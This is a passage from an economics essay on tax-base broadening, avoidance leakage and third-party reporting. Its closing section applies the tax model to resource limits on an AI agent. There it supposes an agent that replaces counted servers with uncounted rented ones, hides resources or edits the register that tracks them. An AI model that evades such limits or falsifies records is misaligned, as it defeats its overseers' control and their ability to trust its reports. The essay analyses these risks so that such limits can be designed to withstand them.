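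In a revised version, Kopczuk (2004) reports that most of the variation in d came from reforms and inflation changing the incentive to itemise, rather than from changes to individual deductions, and that his results hardly change if the instrument uses only that variation. The study is therefore better evidence about access to deductions in general than about any particular deduction.

### The elasticity with and without deductions

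For married people, e₀ was 0.086, too small to distinguish from zero, and β was 0.942, with a standard error of 0.257. A married taxpayer with no deductions would hardly respond to the tax rate, while one with a d of 0.2 would have an elasticity of about 0.27. Kopczuk's estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.16 for people with incomes below $30,000 and 0.29 for those above $100,000. When he split married people by income, β stayed between 0.67 and 0.90, which suggests the rich respond more strongly mainly because they have more to deduct.

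In the theoretical model, the elasticity is 1 − b, or d. The estimates come very close to this, but probably by coincidence, because the model describes taxable income when total earnings are fixed, whereas B is income before deductions. If a couple respond to a higher tax rate by giving more to charity but earn as much as before, their taxable income falls and B stays the same. Kopczuk found that people with more deductions also reduce the income they report before deductions.

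Kopczuk suggests that cheaper charity or medical care may lead some people to work less, which would be a real response. They could also take more of their pay in fringe benefits that never appear on a tax return, which would be avoidance. These responses can't be separated in the data, so the study shows that the total elasticity depends on the base but doesn't isolate the avoidance elasticity. He expects taxable income to respond more than B does and to be more sensitive to the base, though in theory the reverse is possible.

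The instruments also don't fully solve the problem that taxpayers choose their own deductions. They exclude choices made after the law changed, but they are built from first-year deductions, which taxpayers also chose. Homeowners itemise more often than tenants, for instance, and their incomes may have been growing at a different rate. Kopczuk controls for each person's 1979 income and for how far their current income differs from it, but he has to assume that these controls are enough.

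People who dislike paying tax may both collect deductions and respond strongly to tax rates. Comparing people with themselves three years later removes differences in how much they earn, but not in how strongly they respond to tax rates. Part of β could then reflect the kind of person who itemises, and closing deductions would lower the elasticity by less than the estimate implies.

Kopczuk ruled out one simpler explanation. People with many deductions tend to face high tax rates, so d might have reflected an elasticity that rises with the rate. When he added a squared tax rate to the regression, β for married people was still 0.95.

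The results for single people are too erratic to be very useful. Kopczuk sets them aside because many single people were probably young and had large changes in income when they finished their education, and he had no age data to correct for this. With everyone included, e₀ is 0.44 and β is 1.05. The effect of the base is about as large as before, but it accounts for a much smaller part of the total elasticity.

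### Two cents on the dollar

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 reduced the average d from 0.120 in 1985 to 0.073 in 1988. The share of taxpayers who itemised fell from 39% to 29%, and the average d among itemisers fell from 0.28 to 0.23. A more generous standard deduction alone would have raised the average among itemisers, because those still itemising would have been the taxpayers with the most to deduct. The reform must therefore have reduced deductions for them as well.

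To estimate what this was worth, Kopczuk used the formula for the cost to taxpayers of one more dollar of revenue from a flat income tax:

cost = 1 / [1 − e × t / (1 − t)]

Anything above a dollar is the extra loss. The middle column below shows what the rate cut would have achieved with the old tax base.

| | 1985 | 1988 rate, 1985 base | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal tax rate | 21.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
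| Deductible share, d | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.073 |
| Elasticity | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.155 |
| Extra loss per dollar of revenue | 5.7 cents | 4.7 cents | 3.6 cents |

The reform therefore saved about 2 cents per dollar of revenue, more than a third of the original loss. Roughly half of the saving came from lower rates and half from the wider base.

The even split is less certain than it looks in the table. Lower tax rates make deductions less valuable, so the rate cut probably led some people to claim fewer, and the calculation counts this as part of the wider base. The figures for t and d are averages for all taxpayers, but the elasticities come from married people, who had more deductions. Given the standard error of β, the 0.044 fall in the elasticity could plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.07. With the estimates for the whole sample, the elasticity falls from 0.57 to 0.52, a reduction of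 9% rather than 22%.

### Why a single reform can mislead

Kopczuk couldn't detect the effect of the base from a single pair of years, because once he had controlled for past income, one pair left too little variation to separate the base from the rate. For married people, β is 0.51 (standard error 0.53) when he compares only 1985 with 1988, and 0.67 (standard error 0.81) when he compares only 1980 with 1983. When he added neighbouring years, β for married people became distinguishable from zero. It is 1.27 (standard error 0.56) in the comparisons that begin between 1980 and 1982, which exclude the 1986 reform, and 0.62 (standard error 0.27) in those that begin between 1983 and 1987, which exclude the 1981 reform. Both estimates are still much less precise than the one from all the years together.

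Economists who estimate a single elasticity from the 1986 reform usually ignore the reform's effect on how strongly people respond to tax rates, which makes the estimate hard to interpret. Suppose Kopczuk's equation is correct and a high earner's tax rate falls from 50% to 28%. If d stays at 0.3, the elasticity is 0.37 throughout, and dividing the change in log income by the change in the log net-of-tax rate gives 0.37. Now suppose the reform also cuts d to 0.2. The elasticity falls to 0.27, but the same division gives 0.45, which is higher than the true figure before or after the reform. This happens because closing deductions also increased reported income, and the division counts the whole increase as a response to the lower rate. A government that used 0.45 to predict the effect of its next rate change would greatly overestimate the response.

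The rate increases of 1990 and 1993 look like a useful comparison because they came after Congress had broadened the tax base in 1986. In a 1998 US Treasury study, Robert Carroll compared incomes in 1989 and 1995 and found a smaller elasticity than the best-known studies of the 1986 reform had found, as one would expect if the reform had made people less responsive to tax rates.

However, the studies also differed in which taxpayers they included, and Kopczuk shows how much this matters. Using the same data for 1985 and 1988 and the same method, he obtained these elasticities:

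- 2.7 for all taxpayers
- 0.85 for taxpayers in the 22% bracket or above
- 0.35 for taxpayers with incomes above $10,000
- almost exactly zero for taxpayers with incomes above $30,000

Feldstein's and Carroll's results might have differed even if the elasticity had never changed, partly because Feldstein selected his sample by tax rate and Carroll by income. Selecting people by tax bracket leaves out those with high incomes and many deductions. In addition, people who had an unusually bad year in 1985 tended to recover, which can distort the estimated response to the tax cut.

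A longer comparison has similar problems. Emmanuel Saez found clear responses to the 1986 reform but hardly any to the Kennedy tax cut of the mid-1960s. The elasticity evidently varies over time, but much besides the tax base changed over those two decades.

### German deductions

Kopczuk inferred the importance of deductions from their effect on reported income, whereas Doerrenberg, Peichl and Siegloch (2017), in *The elasticity of taxable income in the presence of deduction possibilities*, measured the deductions themselves. German law contains more than 500 deductions. The study uses tax records from 2001 to 2008, when the top rate of the main income tax schedule fell from 48.5% to 42% and the lowest from 19.9% to 15%. Middle rates changed much less, so people taxed at those rates could serve as a comparison group.

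Doerrenberg and colleagues found an elasticity of taxable income between 0.54 and 0.68 and an elasticity of deductions of about −0.9, which means people claim about 0.9% less in deductions when the net-of-tax rate rises by 1%. Deductions in the German data average about 26% of taxable income, so by a rough calculation they account for 0.26 × 0.9, or 0.23, of the taxable income elasticity. This is between a third and a little over two-fifths of the total. The elasticity could fall by roughly that amount if Germany abolished every deduction and people found no substitute.

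An earlier draft, *Sufficient Statistic or Not?* (2014), shows which deductions respond to tax changes. Work-related deductions cover the costs of earning an income, such as commuting. Employers and other third parties often report these costs, and the tax office may deduct them automatically. Other deductions cover personal spending, such as donations, school fees and tax advice, and taxpayers usually have to claim them. The elasticity was only −0.08 for work-related deductions but −3.2 for the others. People seem to adjust the deductions they have a choice about, and third-party reporting probably leaves them less choice.

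The direction of the response was the same in each estimate, but its size depends on the method. The same draft put the elasticity for all deductions at −2.8, and a 2015 version put it between −0.3 and −0.9. Using a different instrument in the 2014 draft raised the elasticity of taxable income from 0.49 to 1.01.

The study also relies on changes in tax rates, not changes in which deductions are allowed. It shows that people use deductions more when they are worth more, which must be true for closing them to reduce the elasticity. It doesn't show what people would do after losing a deduction.

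### Denmark's broader base

Denmark reduced the value of its deductions. Before 1987, a taxpayer in the top bracket saved about 73% of their mortgage interest in tax. Successive reforms stopped people from deducting interest when calculating the higher taxes, and by 2005 the saving had fallen to about 33%. In effect, Denmark broadened its tax base while keeping the interest deduction.

Kleven and Schultz (2014), in *Estimating Taxable Income Responses Using Danish Tax Reforms*, used records for the entire population over the whole period, which gave them about 37 million three-year comparisons. They found that labour income had an elasticity of around 0.05 for employees and 0.10 for the self-employed. Capital income was two to three times as responsive as labour income.

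Kleven and Schultz also compared income before and after deductions. If tax rates on labour and capital income change together, the elasticity is 0.07 for income before deductions and 0.08 for income after them. American studies usually find a much larger gap. Kleven and Schultz conclude that deductions give Danes relatively little extra room for avoidance or evasion.

These estimates are more reliable than most. The share of income going to the richest Danes barely changed, so there was no general rise in top incomes that could be mistaken for a response to tax cuts. The reforms also raised some people's rates and lowered others' at every level of income, and the results are similar across different controls for past income. The comparison with the United States is much weaker, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their tax bases.

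The Danish elasticity for labour income also seems to have fallen over time, from about 0.11 around the 1987 reform to between 0.02 and 0.04 in later reforms. A wider base could explain this, but Kleven and Schultz argue that the 1987 tax changes were large enough for people to notice and act on, while later ones often weren't worth the trouble. They found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.3 for the groups with the largest changes in the late 1980s. Such differences within a single reform fit their explanation better than one based on the tax base.

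### Comparing many studies

Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, used a meta-regression, which treats each estimate as one observation, to examine what explains the size of 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. Neisser found that the elasticity varies with the setting as well as the method. But countries and periods with narrow tax bases may have other things in common, so a correlation across studies can't show that the base causes the differences in elasticity. The same is true of the wide range of corporate elasticities that Agostini and colleagues found across sixteen countries.

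Neisser also found signs of selective reporting, meaning that some results are more likely than others to be reported. The direction of the bias depends on whether the estimate takes deductions into account. Economists often judge the importance of deductions by comparing elasticities before and after deductions, so some of the gap between the two may come from selective reporting.

### What a direct test would require

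None of these studies is a randomised experiment. In a direct test, a government would remove a set of deductions for a random half of its taxpayers, then raise the tax rate for a random half of each group. If the wider base reduces the elasticity, the higher rate should lower reported income by less among people who lost the deductions. Random assignment would keep differences in people's eagerness to avoid tax from biasing the result. Few legislatures would agree to this, but a company could try something similar with copies of an AI agent.

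Kopczuk's study comes closest to showing that a broader base reduces avoidance, because it uses changes in both the base and the rate and follows the same people through them. It makes a reasonable case that the American elasticity depended on access to deductions in the 1980s, if his controls for income are adequate. The German evidence is stronger on a narrower point, that people claim more deductions when tax rates are higher. The differences between the United States and Denmark, and between the 1980s and the 1990s, are consistent with an effect of the base but could have other causes.

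The rest of the case for treating the elasticity as a policy choice relies on theory. The German estimates give the effect of abolishing deductions only if people wouldn't switch to another form of avoidance. No study has observed a government choosing the best combination of base and rate, so the claim that a wider base justifies higher rates comes from the models.

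## What limits base broadening: displaced avoidance and cost

Abolishing a deduction makes people less responsive to tax rates only if they can't easily replace it. Economists have tracked what taxpayers did after a few reforms, and in some cases the replacement cancelled almost the entire gain. Checking more kinds of income also costs money, so a government may have good reasons to stop well short of a complete tax base.

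### Leakage

Leakage, which was 80% in the server example, can be calculated the same way for income. Suppose the legislature starts taxing the insurance of the employee who gets $80,000 in cash and $20,000 in untaxed insurance. If the employee changed nothing, their taxable income would rise to $100,000. Instead, they work slightly less, which lowers their total pay to $98,000, and persuade their employer to provide $6,000 of it as a company car, which is still untaxed. Their taxable income is then $92,000, which is $8,000 less than if they had changed nothing. The car accounts for $6,000 of that difference, so leakage is 75%. At a 30% rate, the government collects $3,600 in additional tax instead of the $6,000 it expected. Without the car, it would have collected $5,400.

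The employee's tax return shows the $92,000 but not the car. To measure leakage, an economist needs data on whatever people switched to, so most of the evidence comes from cases where the substitute appears in some other record.

Sometimes the income reappears on another tax return. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the corporate tax rate from 46% to 34% and the top individual rate to 28%, so the top individual rate, which had been above the corporate rate, was now below it. The act also paid for the lower individual rates by broadening the corporate tax base, as Kopczuk notes, and this gave business owners another reason to leave that base. A corporation with few shareholders could choose pass-through status, under which it pays no corporate tax and its owners pay individual income tax on its profits. Many did so immediately after the reform.

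Individual tax returns then showed a surge in top incomes, part of which was profit that had previously appeared on corporate returns. Saez and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that half of the increase came from the corporate base, where it had faced an average tax of 30%. On those figures, an extra $100 on individual returns brought in $28 of individual tax but cost the government $15 of corporate tax. The net gain was $13, less than half of the gain calculated from individual returns alone.

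### Other lines on the same tax return

A firm that pays tax on its profit can misreport either its revenue or its costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began checking revenue. Firms in Ecuador have to list how much they buy from each supplier, so the authority can estimate a firm's sales by adding up its customers' lists. It also receives data from card companies, customs and banks. The authority made little use of this information until 2011, when it began comparing the data with old corporate tax returns. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 emails, some to the same firms, asking firms that had reported too little revenue to file corrected returns. The emails concerned years that were already over, so any correction changed only what a firm reported.

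Most firms ignored the email. Between 11% and 19% filed a correction, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived, and the authority could legally prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice in person, which was too expensive for so many firms.

Firms that did raise their reported revenue treated the authority's figure as a target. When the email stated how much revenue the authority knew about, they added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the firms filing a correction matched the figure exactly. When the email gave no figure, they added 36 cents. But for each dollar of added revenue, firms reported 96 cents of additional costs, so their taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy.

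If every firm contacted about 2009 and 2010 had accepted the authority's figure and kept its reported costs unchanged, tax collections would have risen by about $193 million. Counting only the firms that filed corrections, the increase would have been about $23 million. The authority actually collected about $2 million. Most of the potential revenue was lost because firms didn't respond, and most of the remainder was lost because the firms that did respond claimed more costs.

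Some of these costs may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all corporate returns claimed lower costs than other firms' records showed. A firm trying to pay less tax might do this because the authority chooses whom to audit partly by comparing profit with revenue. A firm declaring a profit of $10,000 looks more suspicious with $500,000 of revenue and $490,000 of costs than with $50,000 of revenue and $40,000 of costs. Firms that hide revenue therefore have a reason to hide some costs too, and can claim them later if the authority finds the revenue.

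Carrillo and colleagues still think that at least some of the added costs were false. Firms tended to report the added costs where they were hardest to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". More than a quarter of the firms contacted had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to explain as carelessness. The tax authority could have audited the firms to find out whether the costs were real, but it was using other firms' records to avoid the expense of audits.

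The United States made a similar change in 2011, when it began requiring card companies and services such as PayPal to report each business's receipts to the tax authority on Form 1099-K. The form leaves out cash sales and expenses. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examined the 2004 to 2012 tax returns of all sole proprietors, people who run a business without a separate company. About a million of the 23 million sole proprietors received the form.

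Its overall effect on reported income seems to have been small. Businesses whose clients already reported some payments to the tax authority should have been less affected than those facing such reports for the first time, but both groups' receipts grew at nearly the same pace.

The effect was much larger for a minority of businesses. About a tenth of those that received the form declared receipts within 5% of the amount on it. Slemrod and colleagues compared them with businesses that declared more than twice the amount on the form, and allowed for differences in how fast the groups had been growing. Businesses that matched the form exactly declared about 20% more receipts and about 17% more expenses in 2011 than they otherwise would have. The extra expenses were mainly under "Other Expenses", much as in Ecuador, and net income hardly changed.

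Nail salons and beauty salons were the most common businesses in this group. Salons probably take a good deal of cash, so many likely declared only the card payments that the authority knew about. Other businesses may have matched the form honestly, since an online shop, for example, can receive all its income electronically. The form did help by getting more people to file. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the exact matchers wouldn't have filed a business return without it.

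A later study, *Small Business Tax Compliance under Third-party Reporting* (Adhikari, Alm and Harris, 2021), found less displacement. It compared areas where customers often pay by card with areas where they pay more in cash. The new form modestly increased the receipts that businesses reported and did not significantly increase deductions overall. Smaller firms and those selling to consumers did claim more deductions, but not enough to cancel the increase in receipts. The two American studies are compatible if the nearly complete offset occurred only among the minority that Slemrod and colleagues singled out.

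### Other countries and other assets

Taxpayers can also respond by moving money abroad or from one foreign country to another. In April 2009, the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties on sharing bank information. The havens had signed more than 300 by the end of the year, although almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens and did nothing for the countries losing tax. The treaties were also fairly weak. France could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect, but couldn't ask for a list of French account holders.

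Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential quarterly data from the end of 2003 to mid-2011 on the deposits that residents of each country held in thirteen havens. They could compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries agreed to share information, with pairs of countries without a treaty as a comparison group. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the total, which Johannesen and Zucman consider plausible, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

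Most of this money went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Between 2008 and mid-2011, Cyprus signed two treaties that met the international standard, and deposits there rose 60% from their 2007 level. Guernsey signed nineteen, and its deposits fell 15%. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion, so leakage across the havens as a whole was close to complete. Covering every pair of haven and country would have taken about 11,000 treaties.

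Most evaders seem not to have moved their deposits at all. They may have thought, with some reason, that a treaty hardly increased their risk of being caught. The United States had more than 80 tax treaties but made only 894 requests for information between 2006 and 2010. A single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

In 2014, governments agreed on a stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks in more than 100 countries and territories now identify their foreign account holders and report balances and income every year to their local tax authorities, which automatically pass the information to the holders' home countries. The standard hasn't reduced the amount of money offshore. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that about 7% of the world's household financial wealth is held offshore,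 much the same as in 2001.

However, the owners now hide much less of it. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of research on the standard, reports that owners used to conceal more than 90% of offshore wealth from their tax authorities. In Denmark, automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of the offshore tax gap. A study of deposits alone would miss this improvement, because a Dane can start declaring a Swiss account without moving the money.

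Some people have moved their wealth into assets that the standard doesn't cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate. By January 2026, 50 countries had committed to exchanging information on property and 75 on crypto-assets, but the first exchanges aren't due until 2028. People can also hold an account through a company that they describe as an active business, because banks don't have to report the owners of active businesses. Havens report about 40% less wealth under the standard than researchers estimate foreigners keep there.

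Coverage also depends heavily on where people live. According to Godar and Vergara, some form of automatic exchange covers almost all the offshore wealth of North Americans and Europeans, but leaves out 37% of the offshore wealth of sub-Saharan Africans and 48% of that held by people in the Middle East and North Africa. The United States, where Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth, hasn't joined the standard. It sends some information abroad under its own system, but its banks don't have to identify the people behind company accounts. Exchange agreements cover 76% of Latin American offshore wealth if the American system is counted, but only 44% if wealth held in the United States remains largely secret.

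Estimates of how much remains hidden worldwide differ greatly. Oxfam (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at roughly 2–4% of world GDP since 2018, using data that end in 2022. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) gives about $13.6 trillion, several times more. Denmark's results come from detailed administrative records, but Parrinello warns that other countries may not achieve the same reduction because they differ in the quality of the data they receive and in their ability to use it.

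### Why some reforms leak more than others

The 2009 treaties left tax evaders with nearly perfect substitutes. An account in Singapore serves them about as well as one in Zurich, and moving the money costs little. Closing one route is pointless if another is almost as good, so a series of sensible reforms can look worthless.

Suppose the tax rate is 30% and people can shelter income through scheme A, which costs 10 cents per dollar sheltered, or scheme B, which costs 12 cents. Everyone uses A. If the government closes only A, they switch to B, pay 2 cents more per dollar and still avoid the tax. If it closes only B, nothing changes. But if it closes both and the next-best scheme costs 35 cents, avoiding the tax costs more than paying it, so a client who had sheltered $10,000 would pay $3,000 in tax.

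A government that evaluated the two reforms separately would reject both. Slemrod and Kopczuk's rule, which compares the cost of a small extension of the base with its benefit, wouldn't reveal the problem, because in their model every extension brings some benefit. Johannesen and Zucman drew a similar conclusion from the tax havens and recommended a "big bang" agreement that covers all of them at once. The Common Reporting Standard came much closer to this than the treaties had, which is probably one reason it got better results, though automatic reporting is also far stronger than reporting on request.

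When a reform closes one way of avoiding tax, the next way is usually harder for some people than for others, so even a partial reform leads some of them to pay. There may also be no good substitute. The United States once let taxpayers claim an exemption for each dependent without giving the person's Social Security number. After it began requiring the number, claims fell by seven million, and most of the missing claims had been fraudulent. Taxpayers who had invented a child presumably had no other claim that was as easy to make.

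Leakage also tends to be lower when a third party reports the substitute. The US tax authority estimated that in 2006 people properly reported 99% of wages that employers reported and withheld tax from, but only 44% of income with little or no reporting. The gap probably overstates the effect of reporting alone, since withholding matters too and wage earners differ from business owners in other ways. In Ecuador and the United States, the new information covered revenue but few or no expenses, and firms offset the extra revenue they reported by claiming more expenses. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments in this position might allow only deductions they can easily verify.

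But the third party has to be reasonably independent. Parrinello describes a study of leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man, many of whose clients lived in countries that take part in the reporting standard. The bank didn't have to report 81% of those clients' wealth, because the rules let it pass the duty to smaller firms such as funds and trust companies. Clients controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves. Enforcement also matters. The standard increased the money people brought home by up to 73% where havens enforced it strictly, but researchers found no response where enforcement was weak.

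A company might have the same difficulty counting its AI agent's rented servers if it relied on records the agent could edit.

### The cost of each addition

The cost of checking limits how many avoidance routes a government can close. In *A Note on Optimal Taxation and Administrative Costs* (1979), Shlomo Yitzhaki asked how many goods a government should tax when each additional one costs something to administer. A government that taxes only a few goods needs a high rate to raise enough revenue, and people respond by buying more untaxed goods. Taxing more goods raises the same amount at a lower rate and with less distortion, but it costs more to administer.

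Kopczuk names this work as one of the foundations of the model he built with Slemrod, and the Cobb-Douglas preferences used there can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each person has $100,000 to spend and the government needs to collect $20,000 from each. In the table, the deadweight loss is the most a person would pay to escape the tax, minus that $20,000.

| Share of spending taxed | Tax rate needed | Deadweight loss per person | Saving from the last step |
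|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | $2,540 | |
| 60% | 33.3% | $1,595 | $945 |
| 70% | 28.6% | $985 | $610 |
| 80% | 25.0% | $558 | $427 |
| 90% | 22.2% | $243 | $315 |
| 100% | 20.0% | $0 | $243 |

If each step cost $400 per person, the government should stop at 80%, because the next step would save only $315. The calculation leaves out the extra tax needed to pay for administration. Including it would tend to make the best base a little narrower.

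John Wilson's *On the Optimal Tax Base for Commodity Taxation* (1989) extended the analysis to goods that are closer or more distant substitutes than Yitzhaki had assumed. The closer the substitutes, the more a partial tax distorts what people buy. Leaving a good untaxed does little harm if hardly anyone would switch to it, and taxing it may not be worth the expense. The government can justify spending much more to tax a good that many people would switch to.

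Some things also cost more than others to add to the base. Ecuador's tax authority could check firms' revenue by computer, using lists that firms already had to file, but it had to visit firms in person to check their costs. The Common Reporting Standard can be too expensive for poorer countries. A country normally has to collect and send data to receive any, and many governments can't afford the systems or meet the data protection rules. Godar and Vergara suggest that richer countries should send information to the poorest ones without asking for any in return.

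### Windows and turnover

A government can also save money by taxing something easy to count in place of what it wants to tax. England did this in 1696, when it introduced a tax on windows. Richer households tended to have more windows, and an assessor could count them from the street. Britain kept the tax until 1851.

In *The Window Tax* (2015), Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab describe how people avoided the tax by boarding up windows and building houses with very few. A family that blocked a window was no poorer than before, so the number of windows became a worse guide to what the family could afford. The family also had less light and fresh air, and the government collected nothing in return, which made the deadweight loss unusually visible.

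The tax rates gave people more reason to block windows. Under the 1747 schedule, a household with nine windows paid nothing for them, but one with ten paid sixpence for each, so the tenth window cost five shillings a year. The rate per window rose again at fifteen and twenty windows. Oates and Schwab found in local tax records that houses with nine, fourteen or nineteen windows were far more common than houses with ten, fifteen or twenty. A constant charge per window would have removed this clustering, but people would still have had a reason to block windows.

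Pakistan's minimum tax on companies is also crude but has worked much better. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studied a period when companies generally owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was larger. Turnover is total sales, before deducting costs. A company with $1 million of sales therefore owed at least $5,000. Once its claimed costs had brought its reported profit down to about $14,300, or 1.43% of turnover, claiming more didn't reduce its tax further.

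This threshold also gave Best and colleagues a way to measure evasion. A company above it saves 35 cents in tax for each false dollar of costs it reports, while a company below it saves nothing. The incentive to produce changes much less at the threshold, because the turnover tax rate is so low. If many companies report a profit of almost exactly 1.43% of turnover, they have probably inflated their costs until adding more would save no tax. Best and colleagues found this clustering and estimated that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

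Turnover, however, is a bad measure of what a company can afford to pay. A wholesaler with $1 million of sales and a true profit of $10,000 would owe $3,500 under the profit tax but owes $5,000 under the turnover tax, which is half its profit. A further $1,000 sale that earned $4 before tax would lose money, because the tax on it would be $5. A product that passes through three companies before reaching the customer is taxed three times, which encourages companies to merge just to save tax. A well-enforced profit tax has none of these effects.

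Best and colleagues nevertheless estimated, using a model fitted to the Pakistani data, that taxing turnover instead of profit could raise tax revenue by 74% without reducing companies' total after-tax profits. The gain comes from lower evasion. Because this estimate depends on a model, it is less certain than the clustering. Carrillo and colleagues consider their findings from Ecuador complementary, because firms there could also misreport costs more easily than revenue.

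Turnover and windows are both easy to count, but turnover is much harder to change. A householder could brick up a few windows to reduce the tax. A company would find it harder to hide sales, because its customers and bank often have their own records, and actually selling less means losing business. Profit is a better guide than turnover to what a company can pay, but an authority that can't check costs ends up taxing whatever profit the company chooses to report, so the most accurate measure isn't always the best one to tax. As the authority gets better at checking costs, the turnover tax prevents less evasion but distorts production as much as before, and the case for taxing profit becomes stronger.

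## The tax model applied to a limit on an AI agent

A company that limits an AI agent has much the same problem as a tax authority choosing between profit and turnover. It can't count power itself, only proxies such as servers and money, which the agent may be able to replace. Most of the terms from public finance have a fairly natural equivalent:

| Income tax | Limit on an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Tax base | The resources that the limit counts |
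| Tax rate, t | The charge on counted resources, or the tightness of a cap |
| Real response | Getting by with fewer resources, and so having less power |
| Avoidance | Switching to useful resources that the limit doesn't count |
| Evasion | Hiding counted resources or falsifying the register |
| Base broadening | Counting more kinds of resource |
| Deadweight loss | Useful work that the agent stops doing or does less efficiently |
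| Cost of administration | The cost of monitoring the agent |
| Revenue | None under a cap; under a charge, money the company pays itself |

A charge could be an internal price. Suppose the company gives its agent a budget and takes back 50 cents of every dollar the agent spends on counted resources. The agent then has to spend $2 of its budget to get $1 of server time, so the tax rate is 50%. A cap has no rate, but tightening a cap, like raising a rate, gives the agent more reason to look for substitutes.

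Revenue is the term that fits worst, and this changes what counts as a good result.

### Raising money and changing behaviour

A government that taxes income wants to raise money without changing how people behave. A company gains nothing if its agent carries on as before and pays the charge, because the money already belonged to the company. Both want a small avoidance response, but the company wants a large real response and the government wants a small one.

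The limit is therefore closer to a corrective tax, a tax on something harmful, such as pollution. Most taxes distort people's decisions, but a well-designed corrective tax can reduce a distortion that already exists, as *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?* (Marron and Morris, 2016) points out. A factory owner who pays nothing for the factory's smoke will produce too much of it, and a tax equal to the harm gives the owner a reason to limit the smoke to the right amount.

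The two aims can lead to opposite judgements of the same tax. In *Taxing Externalities*, Kotchen (2022) uses figures from an earlier study to estimate the effects of a US tax on aircraft noise. At $127 per flight, the tax would have reduced the number of flights by only 0.7%, raised about $850 million a year and made the country better off by about $13 million, or 1.5 cents for each dollar collected. A finance minister would be pleased with a base that hardly shrinks, but people living near an airport would barely notice any reduction in noise. By contrast, Kotchen estimates that a carbon tax of $50 a tonne on coal would produce a net benefit of about $12 per dollar of revenue, partly because burning coal does so much harm and partly because its users would respond strongly.

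Suppose each hour of server time creates a risk that the company would pay $1 to avoid, and the company charges its agent $1 an hour. The agent gives up 100 hours that were worth between nothing and a dollar each, or 50 cents on average. The company avoids $100 of risk and loses $50 of useful work, so it comes out $50 ahead. An agent that responded twice as strongly to the charge would give up 200 hours, and the company would come out $100 ahead.

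Another agent also uses 100 fewer counted hours, but it replaces 80 of them with equally risky rented hours that the company doesn't count. The company now avoids only $20 of risk. If giving up or replacing an hour costs 50 cents on average, as before, the adjustment costs $50, and the company would have been $30 better off with no charge. On these assumptions, a charge equal to the full risk does more harm than good once leakage passes 50%. With 80% leakage, the best charge is 20 cents, but if the agent's response shrinks in proportion to the charge, the company ends up only $2 better off than with no charge.

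Leakage on this scale happens with real corrective taxes. The American Marketing Association's *Stocking Up on Soda* (2021) describes a study by Stephen Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao of Philadelphia's tax on sugary drinks. Sales of taxed drinks fell by 46% in the city, but more than half of the lost sales moved to shops within six miles of its border, where the tax didn't apply. The net fall was 22%.

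### How well an imperfect proxy can do

Even without leakage, a corrective tax usually falls on a stand-in for the harm, just as a resource-based limit falls on a stand-in for power. A method for judging the stand-in comes from Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, which a journal published in 2020. In their model, each unit of product j does harm h(j), which buyers ignore. The ideal tax on each product equals its harm. A regulator who can see only a proxy, such as a fuel rating, has to set the tax as a linear function of the proxy and will get some products wrong. As with the deadweight loss of an income tax, the loss rises with the square of the error:

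loss = ½ × r × sum of [t(j) − h(j)]²

Here t(j) is the tax on product j, and r is how much purchases of a product fall when its tax rises by a dollar. The regulator does best by minimizing the sum of squared errors, as an ordinary regression of harm on the proxy does. The regression's R², the share of the variation in harm that the proxy explains, is then also the share of the possible gain that the proxy tax achieves. Jacobsen and colleagues measure this gain relative to a flat tax equal to the average harm, so an R² of zero means the proxy adds nothing to a flat tax, though a flat tax may still be much better than no tax.

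For example, suppose an agent can use four types of server that cost $1, $2, $3 and $4 an hour, and that an hour on each creates a risk worth $2, $2, $6 and $6. A flat charge of $4 an hour is wrong by $2 for each type, and the squared errors add up to 16. The best charge based on price is $1.60 for each dollar of price, which comes to $1.60, $3.20, $4.80 and $6.40. Its squared errors add up to 3.2, so R² is 1 − 3.2/16, or 0.8. Switching from the flat charge to this one would give the company 80% of what it would gain by switching to charges that exactly match the risk.

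The calculation works without an estimate of how strongly buyers respond, which would be convenient for something as new as an AI agent. But it requires measuring the harm, and power is hard to measure.

Some proxies do very well on this test and others badly. American fuel-economy rules still rely on a laboratory test from 1978, although the government introduced a more accurate one in 2008. Jacobsen and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings and found an R² above 0.97, so the old test works almost as well as long as the regulator corrects for its general overstatement of fuel economy. But the rules also don't account for how far a car will travel before its owner scraps it. Models with the same rating differ so much in lifetime mileage that the rating explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions. A limit that counts an agent's servers but not how long it runs them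 could have a similar weakness.

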